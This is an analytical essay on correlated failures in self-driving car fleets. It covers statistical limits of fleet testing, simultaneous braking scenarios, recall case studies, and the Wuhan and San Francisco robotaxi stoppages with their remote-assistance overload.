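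The model is too general to fit to data. Three machines have seven possible groups, 20 machines have more than a million, and for a million cars the number of groups has 301,030 digits. So analysts have to decide in advance which groups matter. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For cars, the natural groups would be those that share a software version, a city or a network operator. Nuclear analysts have modeled common causes of failure since the 1970s, but the NRC has still recommended more research on causes that affect several reactor units. Those failures are the closest nuclear equivalent of a failure across cars.

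### How many independent cars a fleet is worth

The variance formula also shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of testing more cars. Suppose engineers estimate q from the share of n cars that fail in an hour. With correlation c, the estimate is only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent cars, the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

| Correlation c | 100 cars | 1,000 cars | 1,000,000 cars |
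|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of cars never exceeds 1/c, however many the company adds. In the beta-factor model with rare failures, c is almost equal to β, so with a β of 1%, which is near the low end of the checklists, a million cars count as at most about 100 independent cars. More hours still help if the causes of failure in different hours are independent, because each hour is then a new draw.

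In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a related result for AI agents that share one foundation model. The result concerns expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. As the number of agents grows, independent errors average out, but the shared model keeps expected shortfall above a floor, no matter how many agents are added. Their parameters are illustrative, so the result does not estimate the floor for any real fleet.

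The effective sample size can mislead because it averages over trials with and without a mass failure, and engineers nearly always see trials without one. In the trial with c = 0.01, for example, the formula counts 100 cars as 50 independent ones. The fleet-wide cause, which can stop a million cars, would occur once in about 11,400 years, so it will almost certainly not occur during the trial. If it doesn't, the 100 cars measure the independent 99% of the failure rate about as well as 100 independent cars would. They provide almost no information about the 1% that comes from the fleet-wide cause.

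### What a long clean record can hide

Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that test hours without failures do not always increase confidence in a system. They extend the conservative Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues to cases where an assessor suspects that failures may come in runs, so that one failed mile makes the next more likely to fail.

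The earlier assessor, who was 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, needed 69 million miles without a death to reach 95%. Suppose this assessor also gives a 5% probability to the car being slightly worse than human drivers on average, with failures so perfectly clustered that it fails either on every mile or on none. The odds between the good car and this one are 18:1. The clustered car is about as likely to get through a billion miles as through one, because if it doesn't fail on the first mile, it never will. Clean miles therefore cannot raise the odds above 18:1, so no amount of failure-free driving can bring the assessor to 95% confidence, which requires 19:1.

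A long enough clean record even lowers the assessor's confidence that the car is good. The good car has a death about once in 10 billion miles, so it has only a 37% chance of driving that far without one, while the clustered car's chance is still close to 100%. After 10 billion clean miles, the odds that the car is good have dropped below 7:1, and the assessor's confidence is at most 87%.

Salako and Zhao model successive miles driven by one system, not cars running side by side. But the central step also applies to a fleet, because if either all the cars fail or none do, a million cars are as likely as one to get through an hour without a failure. The method is also deliberately pessimistic. An assessor with evidence that the cars share very little could assign perfect clustering a probability far below 5%, and then ordinary mileage would be enough. That evidence would have to come from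 studying the design, because failure-free miles cannot provide it.

Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can, surprisingly, help build confidence, because isolated failures followed by long clean runs rule out perfect clustering. Confidence can then grow toward certainty. This is less reassuring for a fleet operator. Occasional failures of single cars show that some failures are independent, but a rare cause that affects the whole fleet may also exist.

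### Where the argument is too strong

Many common causes of failure are local, such as a blizzard that closes one region or a power cut in one city. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a formula for computers in orbit that also fits this case. The effective failure rate is the independent rate plus, for each group of machines that can fail together, the rate of that shared failure times the share of total capacity it destroys.

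Suppose the million cars are in 100 similar cities, 10,000 in each, and every failure has a local cause that stops all the cars in a city, on average once per million hours in each city. Some city then loses all its cars about every 14 months. If the company tests 100 cars in one city for a year, it has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If it tests one car in each of the 100 cities instead, the chance falls to 42%, the same as with independent failures, because the company now observes 100 city-years. Showing that local causes stop a typical city's cars less than once per million hours would take 3.4 years with the test cars spread across the cities, instead of 342 years with all of them in one city.

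More test cars do add information about local causes, provided that the company spreads them out. But a company with one car in each city would see single failures and could easily mistake them for independent ones. With two cars in each of 50 cities, it could see whether cars in the same city fail together, though it would observe half as many cities as it would with one car in each.

More cars also help if a cause hits only part of the fleet. Suppose an event stops 1% of the cars at random. A trial of 100 cars has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a trial of 300 has a 95% chance. In general, if an event stops each car with probability p, a trial needs about 3/p cars for a 95% chance of including one that stops. Beyond that number, extra cars add very little, and the company again has to wait for the event to happen.

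A year of testing has at least a 95% chance of revealing any fleet-wide cause of failure that occurs three or more times a year. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that had 30 faults while collecting training data. Nineteen began with a computing or network problem, such as exhausted memory or an interrupted connection, and these affected 18 robots. Nine were hardware faults, which affected only six robots. Even a short run can show which kind of fault affects the most robots. To find out whether the 18 robots failed together, engineers would also have to compare the times of the faults, since one network interruption and 18 separate memory problems could produce the same count.

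Engineers can test for a trigger they already suspect instead of waiting for it to occur. For instance, they can set a car's clock forward to the next daylight saving change. Koopman and Wagner describe tests that deliberately fed robots faulty inputs and found software that mishandled clocks when they jumped or ran backwards. They report that such tests commonly find defects that extensive field testing has missed. The 342-year figure applies when engineers learn about a cause by waiting for it to occur, which is their only option if nobody has thought of it.

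Companies cannot calculate the risk of mass failure just by measuring the correlation between failures. Babbs and Johnson show this with an example of 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a correlation of 7.66% between every pair. The average is 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 61. Three models that banks commonly use put the chance of 500 or more defaults between 0.04% and 0.11%. But the default probability and correlation alone allow any value from zero to 1.8%, and the chance that all 1,000 loans default can be as high as 0.4%. The banks' models roughly agree because they rest on similar assumptions, and losses this large are too rare for data to test them.

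Two fleets of a million cars can have the same failure rate and pairwise correlation but fail in different ways. Suppose each car fails on average once per million hours, and the correlation between any two cars' failures in the same hour is 0.01. In one fleet that fits these numbers, an average of 0.99 cars fail alone each hour, and all million fail together about once in 11,400 years. In another, no car fails alone, but about every 14 months an event stops roughly 10,000 cars at random, and in practice the whole fleet never stops at once. Towing companies would prepare very differently for the two fleets. Engineers who knew the failure rate and the pairwise correlation exactly still could not tell which fleet they had unless they also knew how many cars fail in each event.

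### What "cannot capture" means

Tests can reveal some joint failures. A year's trial will probably reveal a fleet-wide cause that occurs every few months, and a trial spread across many places can reveal much rarer local causes. Deliberate tests can find a defect if engineers have guessed its trigger. But failure-free driving cannot show that an unforeseen cause able to stop the whole fleet is as rare as it should be. If such a cause occurs once a century, a year's trial has about a 1% chance of encountering it, whether the company tests ten cars or 100,000.

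Some failures happen only in a large fleet, so a small trial would not reveal them however long it lasted. Ten remote assistance workers may easily handle requests from 100 cars but be overwhelmed when 10,000 cars send requests in the same minute, and running the 100 cars for 342 years would not expose this problem.

Vehicle-hours are therefore the wrong unit for claims about joint failure. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* argues that even a target rate for joint events is incomplete unless it defines the event and specifies what share of machines it affects, how long it lasts and what state they recover to. A car company could publish the same details for each incident, along with how many years and in how many separate places it has run its current software.

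## One defect in every car: millions braking at once

Suppose the control system in the thought experiment is in 10 million cars and wrongly orders them all to stop at the same moment. Individual cars already brake by mistake, which drivers know as phantom braking. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, describes it in cars from many manufacturers. By May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. But these cars braked on different roads on different days, sometimes perhaps because of a shadow. A mass stop would need a defect that millions of cars share and a trigger that reaches all of them within seconds.

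### How one fault could reach every car

The simplest shared trigger is the date. GPS satellites broadcast the week number in ten bits, so the count returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. It last did so around midnight Greenwich time on the night of April 6, 2019. If one model of receiver mishandles the change, every receiver of that model does so at the same moment. On January 1, 2022, the clocks in many older Hondas and Acuras went back 20 years. This was only a nuisance, because the clocks didn't affect the brakes. To cause a mass stop, a wrong time would have to reach the driving software, which might then reject every camera image as out of date and respond as if the cameras had failed.

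A faulty satellite signal could affect cars across a continent almost as quickly, for instance by making cars on a highway register as being on a parallel street with a much lower speed limit. A faulty map also reaches every car that downloads it, but most map errors concern one place, so cars encounter them one after another. A defect can involve the map as much as the software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) defined the 672 recalled cars by both their software release and their map version.

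An update can introduce a new defect, but cars install it at different times, usually while parked, and the defect takes effect only when each car meets the conditions that trigger it. Suppose a million moving cars each brake falsely once an hour, at independent times. About 278 would start braking every second, and if each stop took just under four seconds, about 1,000 would be braking at any one time. That would be a public emergency, but a clock error could make all million brake in the same second.

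Manufacturers also use the same channel to send commands that switch features off, and an intruder who took control of it could reach as many cars as the manufacturer can. In a 2015 demonstration, security researchers remotely disabled a single Jeep on a highway with a journalist at the wheel.

Whether a shared fault makes cars brake depends on what their designers chose as the safe response. Driver assistance can usually hand control back to the driver. A driverless car can't, so it enters its minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop. Many kinds of shared fault could therefore halt a robotaxi fleet. Privately owned cars are far more numerous, but a fault would have to affect their brakes to make them stop.

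### How many cars would brake, and what would happen behind them

At any moment most cars are parked. If each of the 10 million cars drives for an hour a day, an average of one in 24, or about 417,000, is moving at once. For a million moving cars to brake at an average moment, 24 million cars would need to have the defect. Fewer cars would brake if the defect acted at midnight, when few are on the road. If one car in ten is moving at rush hour, a fleet of 10 million is enough for a million cars to brake.

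A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) that brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tires on a dry road, stops in

30² / (2 × 8) = 56 m

A car without the defect is following 45 m behind it. The second car travels 45 m during the 1.5 seconds its driver takes to react, then needs another 75 m to stop, braking at 6 m/s². That makes 120 m, but the 45 m gap and the 56 m that the first car covers while stopping give the driver only 101 m. The second car hits the first at 15 m/s, half its original speed. A driver who follows 1.5 seconds behind at 50 km/h also hits at half speed, 25 km/h.

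In general, the gap that the second driver needs is

v × t + (v² / 2) × (1/b − 1/a)

where v is the speed of both cars, t the reaction time, a the braking of the car in front and b the braking of the car behind. With the numbers above, the gap has to be 64 m. If every car on the road has the defect, they all start braking in the same instant and equally hard. Then t is zero and a equals b, so the required gap is zero as well, and all the cars can stop in their lanes without touching.

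Mixed traffic is worse because some cars brake and the drivers behind them have to brake in response. If a share p of cars, scattered at random through the traffic, has the defect, then p(1 − p) of all cars brake falsely in front of an unaffected one. This is 9% when one car in ten has the defect, 25% when half do, and zero when all do. Trucks make mixed traffic more dangerous. A loaded truck braking at 4.5 m/s² from the same speed and distance would hit the stopped car at about 20 m/s.

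For a rough estimate of the crashes, suppose that all 10 million cars are in the United States, that a quarter of the 417,000 moving ones are on fast roads, and that half of those have another vehicle less than 64 m behind. The fleet would be only 3 or 4% of American vehicles, so almost none of the vehicles behind would have the defect. That gives about 50,000 collisions within a few seconds. At the crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used, American police record that many in about three days. The quarter and the half are guesses, and the estimate leaves out city streets and pile-ups, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful.

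It also assumes that nobody intervenes. In the example with two cars, if the driver in front cancels the braking after 1.5 seconds and holds the remaining speed, the gap never falls below 24 m. Cancelling within about 2.8 seconds still prevents the collision. If nine drivers in ten did this in time, 5,000 collisions would remain. Robotaxi passengers could not cancel the braking this way because they have no accelerator to press.

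### How many stalled cars would gridlock Manhattan

A car that brakes when it shouldn't can usually drive on. But if the software also keeps cars from moving again, the blocked roads may do more harm than the crashes. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how many stalled cars would split a city's street network into disconnected parts. They were considering a deliberate attack but set aside how it would be carried out, so the result applies equally to an accidental failure.

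In the simulation, cars on a three-lane road kept their distance and changed lanes when it helped traffic flow. After 100 seconds, a random selection of them stalled. All traffic stopped in about 85% of the runs, and in the rest it continued at roughly 400 cars an hour per lane. The runs covered everything from empty to full roads and from no cars stalled to all cars stalled, so the 85% is not a forecast. The more useful finding was that the outcome depended on the number of stalled cars per kilometer and hardly at all on how many other cars were on the road.

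The reason is geometric. A road closes when stalled cars stand so close together across all its lanes that no other car can weave between them. Physicists call the formation of such an unbroken barrier percolation. For a road of length L with ℓ lanes and ρ stalled cars per kilometer in each lane, Vivek and colleagues derived the probability of a blockage:

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L) × (2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((L × ρ)^ℓ)

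One stalled car blocks a single-lane street. On a two-lane road, two stalled cars in different lanes block the way if they are less than s = 14 m apart, because another car cannot pass between them. A kilometer of two-lane road with six stalled cars in each lane has 36 pairs of cars in different lanes, and each pair has a 2.8% chance of being close enough to block the road. The chance that at least one pair does is a little over 60%. With a third lane that also has six stalled cars, the chance falls to about 15%, because three cars now have to line up.

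The formula matched the simulations closely. It also held when the researchers picked cars at random from recorded American highway traffic and treated them as stalled. They then took a street map of Manhattan, closed each street at random with the probability the formula gave, and checked which intersections drivers could still travel between. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometer per lane, the network broke into separate pieces. Above 20, nearly every street was blocked.

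Thirteen cars per kilometer per lane is about 10% of the cars that would fill Manhattan bumper to bumper, or 30% of the cars there in intermediate traffic. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stalling 10% of all cars at rush hour would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly, and stalling 20% would stop traffic completely.

The model represents a single moment and assumes that stalled cars are scattered at random. It leaves out traffic diverted from blocked streets onto open ones, which would make things worse, and the drivers and tow trucks that would clear some streets within hours. Manhattan's grid also offers many detours, and the researchers expect cities such as Boston or Atlanta to be more fragile. They made no claim about how likely such an event is. No one can check the result against experience, because New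 York's records show at most about 30 simultaneous accidents.

Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues also estimated that if all of one manufacturer's cars stalled at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be over 40%, and if two manufacturers' cars stalled, it would be over 95%. This assumes that every car could be stopped remotely, which was too pessimistic for 2019 because many of the cars were old and had no network connection. The assumption becomes more realistic as owners replace them.

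Robotaxi fleets are still too small to do this. In the model, more than 95% of Manhattan's street segments stayed open when fewer than 2,500 cars stalled, and 2,500 is more than half of Waymo's American fleet. But in one run, 2,500 stalled cars across the island happened to block over 70% of the roads in the neighborhood just south of Central Park.

### What faulty software has done on real roads

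American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to NHTSA, and their recall filings are the best public record of shared defects in cars. Manufacturers often fix these defects with a software update that doesn't require a visit to a garage. The filings give dates and numbers but rarely describe the tests that the software had passed, so readers have to infer what the tests missed from the conditions that triggered the failure.

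Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes the closest case to the thought experiment. Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla sent an update to drivers with early access to a test version of its Full Self-Driving package. When a car woke from a parked mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep, the link between the chips could fail. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and sometimes miscalculated other vehicles' speeds, so the car warned of or braked for a collision that was not going to happen. This happened repeatedly to some drivers, even at a safe distance from other cars, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*.

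The update affected 11,728 cars. Reports began to arrive on Sunday morning, and within hours Tesla had stopped the rollout and begun switching off automatic emergency braking in affected cars or returning the cars to older software. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will, and on Monday morning they released a fix. Tesla knew of 39 customer reports and no crashes. Since the engineers could reproduce the fault so quickly, they could clearly have tested for it before the release. Apparently they had not tried that sequence of sleeping, waking and meeting other traffic, or had not tried it often enough.

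If Tesla had sent the same update to 10 million cars and owners had reported problems at the same rate, it would have received about 33,000 reports in two days, or one every five seconds. Some of these incidents would probably have ended in crashes. Even then, the cars would not all have stopped at once, because each had to wake up and encounter other vehicles before anything went wrong.

In October 2025, an update to Jeep's Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, cut the power while people were driving. FCA US, which makes Jeeps, reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) that the update could disrupt communication between the car's network unit and the computer that controls its hybrid drive. That computer might then restart without warning. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. The company's first reports of the problem date from October 10. It opened an investigation on October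 14, the same day NHTSA called to pass on more than 200 complaints. FCA US knew of no accidents and temporarily stopped the power losses by changing a setting on its servers.

A car that loses drive power coasts, which gives the driver behind more time than hard braking does, though it may stop in a traffic lane. The company left the cause field blank, so it is unclear which test should have caught the fault. In the Jeep, as in the Tesla, two computers failed to communicate properly, and engineers who tested either one on its own could easily have missed that.

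A single trigger can cause several cars in a fleet to fail one after another, as happened with two Waymo cars in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. One Waymo car predicted the pickup's path wrongly and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which is presumably why its tests had not covered it. But every Waymo car the pickup passed was at risk. The collisions were minor, and nobody was hurt. Waymo knew about them quickly, but it took nine days to begin updating the 444 affected cars and another 23 to finish.

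Waymo's recalls in 2026 were roughly nine times as large because its fleet had grown. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove in. A test of the car's sensors alone would not have revealed the defect, which was in how the software responded to the water. Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars the same day by changing its maps and its rules for driving in bad weather, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A permanent correction is harder because software that stops more readily for water may also stop more often for harmless reflections.

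The construction-zone recall in June covered 3,871 cars. One Waymo car had driven past a ramp closure in Phoenix on April 11, and five did so on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its response to closures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on May 18. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zones or prioritized avoiding other hazards.

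That makes 13 events in 38 days. If they had been independent and spread evenly, the chance of seven or more on a given day would have been about one in 12 million. Calculating this only for the worst day is misleading, and Waymo mentions other events without counting them, but no reasonable correction would make the clustering look like chance. Cars with the same software evidently met the same kind of road works and made the same mistake.

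All of Waymo's driverless cars had new software by June 29, but they entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between October 1 and November 9, three of them on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then ended freeway trips nationwide. In November it issued two recalls of all 4,488 cars, one for entering closed lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already corrected the software for hand signals but was still working on the fix for closed lanes.

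An earlier defect followed a similar course. Software that Waymo released on August 20, 2025 allowed a car to pass a school bus before the bus had folded in its stop sign. Waymo identified such an event from September 22 by monitoring cars in service, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and finished installing a correction on November 17. A year later, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after November 17. Testing can miss a shared defect in the original software and miss it again in the repair.

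### Why no fleet has yet braked all at once

Manufacturers have sent software to cars over the air for more than a decade, and no fleet has ever braked all at once. That is reasonable evidence that the scenario is far-fetched, but by the rule of three, ten years without such an event only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above once every 3.3 years. For most of those years, far fewer cars could receive updates than now.

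A better argument for the skeptics is that several unlikely things would have to happen together. Most of them have already happened separately.

| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| One defect is present in nearly a whole fleet | Yes, in 3,871 Waymo cars |
| An update makes cars brake falsely on public roads | Yes, in a release to 11,728 Tesla cars |
| A date sets off the same fault in many cars at once | Yes, but only in the clocks of Hondas and Acuras |
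| A large fleet brakes hard within a few seconds | No |
| Other vehicles run into cars that braked for no reason | Yes, in separate crashes, according to IEEE Spectrum |
| Cars from one fleet stop and block streets across a city | Yes, in San Francisco and Wuhan |

Cars across a fleet have not yet braked simultaneously, partly because of how they are designed and updated. A car's clock normally has no way to trigger a hard stop, and companies often send an update to a small group first, as Tesla did in 2021. It is also partly luck, because nobody chose what would trigger the defects. Tesla's defect needed a car to wake from a parked mode. If it had needed only a certain time on the clock, the affected cars could have braked together, though only about 500 of the 11,728 would have been moving at an average moment because most would have been parked.

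Companies now correct many shared defects within days, and sometimes limit the danger within hours. Even hours would be too slow in a simultaneous stop, because the two cars in the example collide four seconds after braking begins.

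## Shared networks, cloud services and remote staff

Cars without any defect can fail together if they depend on the same service, such as a mobile network, a cloud server or remote assistance staff. In an outage, every car that needs the service loses it at the same time, whether the fleet has ten cars or 10,000. In an overload, the service works normally, but the cars need more of it than it can supply.

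Engineers can learn a good deal about outages from one car by switching off its modem on a closed track and watching whether it drives on, pulls over or stops in its lane. They need the network operator's records to find out how often the network goes down. A one-car test doesn't show the effects of an overload, because a single car never has to wait behind others for a shared service.

The usual protection against outages is a second service. If a mobile network is down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, and a second, equally reliable network fails independently, both are down together for about a third of a second a year. But one power cut can shut down masts on both networks. If such shared causes account for a tenth of each network's downtime (a β of 10% in the beta-factor model), all the cars in the area lose both networks at the same time for about five minutes a year, roughly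 1,000 times longer than if the failures were independent.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, its largest fleet in China. On the evening of March 31, 2026, many of them stopped in traffic. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin, and traffic officers went out with Apollo Go staff. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some stood in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

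One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that the app still showed the trip as active and that nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger called the service line more than 20 times before someone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Whatever stopped the cars also seems to have overloaded the support staff, who suddenly had a hundred stranded cars to deal with.

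Other drivers ran into some of the stopped cars. Carscoops describes a dashcam video in which an SUV hits a robotaxi in the center lane of a wide highway. The SUV's driver said there was no time to react. People reported at least two more collisions that day. Slashdot's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways* quotes a WIRED report in which a witness saw a minivan that had collided with a stopped robotaxi, and at least a dozen other stopped robotaxis. The police said nobody was injured.

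Early on April 1, the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, which could mean almost anything, and said they were still investigating. Another passenger said a customer service worker had told them there was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Apart from the voice message in Lu's car, this was the closest the company came to an explanation. On April 2, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. In early September, FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

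More specific explanations are speculative. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's servers than had a driving software failure. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars stopped because they lost their link to the cloud, but gives no source. A lost link fits the passengers' accounts best, though support workers may also say "network issue" when nobody knows the cause.

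It is also unclear why about 100 of the 1,000 cars stopped rather than all of them. The count of 100 is a minimum, and some cars were probably parked or charging, but the fault could also have been limited to certain servers or districts. If it stopped every car that was driving, a similar fault could stop a much larger fleet. Baidu could limit the damage by spreading its cars across more servers if the fault hit only the cars that used one server.

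A hundred cars in a 3,000-square-kilometer service area are far too few to break up a street network as in the Manhattan simulation. They caused local jams because they had stopped on some of the city's busiest roads. There had been smaller warnings in Wuhan. In July 2024 several Apollo Go cars stopped in the street and held up traffic, and a month later the company suspended service because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily.

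Apollo Go suspended service throughout the city on April 1, and Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses. In August, passengers could again order cars in three districts, though no car came for some passengers in Caidian, one of the three. As late as November, local authorities said Apollo Go was doing road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？萝卜快跑的规模化考题* (2026). The terms of use that passengers accept now list network failures, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks.

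### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

Much more is known about the stoppage in San Francisco three months earlier, because a regulator asked Waymo about it in public. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from remote assistance staff before it crosses, and it waits until someone answers.

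According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back to their depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. The sun set at about that time, but Waymo does not explain why the requests rose when they did. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most of the city the next day.

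Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that, under the Commission's definition, a car could not end without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, so staff had to fetch a car fewer than 64 times. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of the 7,000 without a long wait.

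The cars handled most of the dark signals well, but their failures at the rest caused serious trouble. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to have them removed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo knows of two cases in which police, firefighters or other emergency workers moved one of its cars by hand. Tow truck operators said they spent hours hauling its cars away.

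Waymo attributed the backlog to too many requests reaching its remote staff over a working connection. Before it gave that explanation, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut off the mobile network and, with it, the remote staff, in which case the remedy would have been a better connection. Philip Koopman, who has co-written several studies on testing driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked less like a software failure in the cars than an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, disagreed that the event was unusual: "California loses power all the time."

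Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. Those outages were much closer to the event than any test on a closed track, but they did not reveal the problem because fewer cars sent requests at once.

### Why 50 cars run smoothly and 1,000 do not

An overload can begin abruptly. In an invented example, a company has ten remote workers, each of whom needs one minute to answer a request. After every ten minutes of driving, each car sends a request and stands still until it gets the answer. With 50 cars, fewer than five workers are busy on average. If the requests come at random times, about one in 80 arrives when all ten workers are busy and then waits about ten seconds.

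Ten workers can answer ten requests a minute. A moving car sends one request every ten minutes, so 100 moving cars send ten a minute, the most the workers can answer. In the long run, no more than 100 cars can be moving at once, however many the company owns. If it owns 1,000, then 900 are stopped, with ten being helped by a worker and 890 in the queue. Each car drives for ten minutes and then is stopped for an hour and a half.

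In general, if s workers need m minutes per request and each car drives for d minutes between requests, the number of cars that can be moving is at most

s × d / m

and the workers fall behind once the fleet is larger than

s × (1 + d / m)

which is 110 cars in the example. The following table assumes that driving times and answering times vary at random around their averages.

| Cars in the fleet | Moving | Standing still | Average wait for a worker |
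|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 19 seconds |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 9 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 89 minutes |

A fleet with enough staff on ordinary days can still become overloaded in this way, though few managers would knowingly plan for it. If 1,000 cars each request help only every 200 minutes, ten workers have about as much to do as with the 50 cars above. If a blackout then makes every car request help after ten minutes of driving, half of the fleet is standing still after about eight minutes, and eventually 900 cars are.

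A trial with 50 cars and ten workers would pass even during a blackout, however long it ran. A trial with 100 cars and one worker, the planned ratio, would fail quickly in a blackout, with about 90 cars standing still. So a small trial can reveal an overload if engineers staff it as thinly as the full service and cause the surge on purpose. They could also use a few cars to measure how often each one requests help at dark signals and how long an answer takes, then calculate the limit from the formula. Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials.

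Waymo's actual ratio is less extreme than the one in the example. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of them were in Arizona and Michigan and the rest were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Having several sites helps if one loses power, but it does not let the same number of people answer more requests.

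With 70 workers and one minute per answer, Waymo could handle 70 requests a minute. If every one of the 7,000 dark signals had led to a request, the average between noon and 11 p.m. would have been about 11 a minute. So average demand can't explain the backlog, unless far fewer workers were on duty in December. The requests may have come in a short burst, as Waymo says, or each answer may have taken much longer than a minute because the worker had to wait for a gap in jammed traffic. The system for sorting and assigning requests may also have worked badly. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo had explained the backlog, that the industry often has inadequate systems for this, and that they can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause.

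### When stopping is the safe response

The cars in San Francisco stood still because their designers considered waiting safer than guessing. The same is probably true of the cars in Wuhan, where an industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended the stop as a deliberate safety strategy. This reasoning is sound for a single car, because it can't run anyone over while it stands still and somebody soon arrives to move it.

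Cars wait much longer for help when many stop at once. Suppose a company has five recovery crews in a city, and each needs 20 minutes to remove a car. If 100 cars break down on different days, they block lanes for about 33 hours in total. If all 100 stop in the same minute, the crews need almost seven hours to remove them. The average car then stands in the road for three and a half hours, and the total rises more than tenfold, to 350 hours. Other drivers are more likely to hit cars that stand in the road longer, and the crews also have to get through the traffic jams.

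Where the cars stop is just as important. Smith has spent four years trying to add a minimum requirement to the definition of "minimal risk condition" in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Without one, a company can use the term for a car that has stopped in the middle of an intersection.

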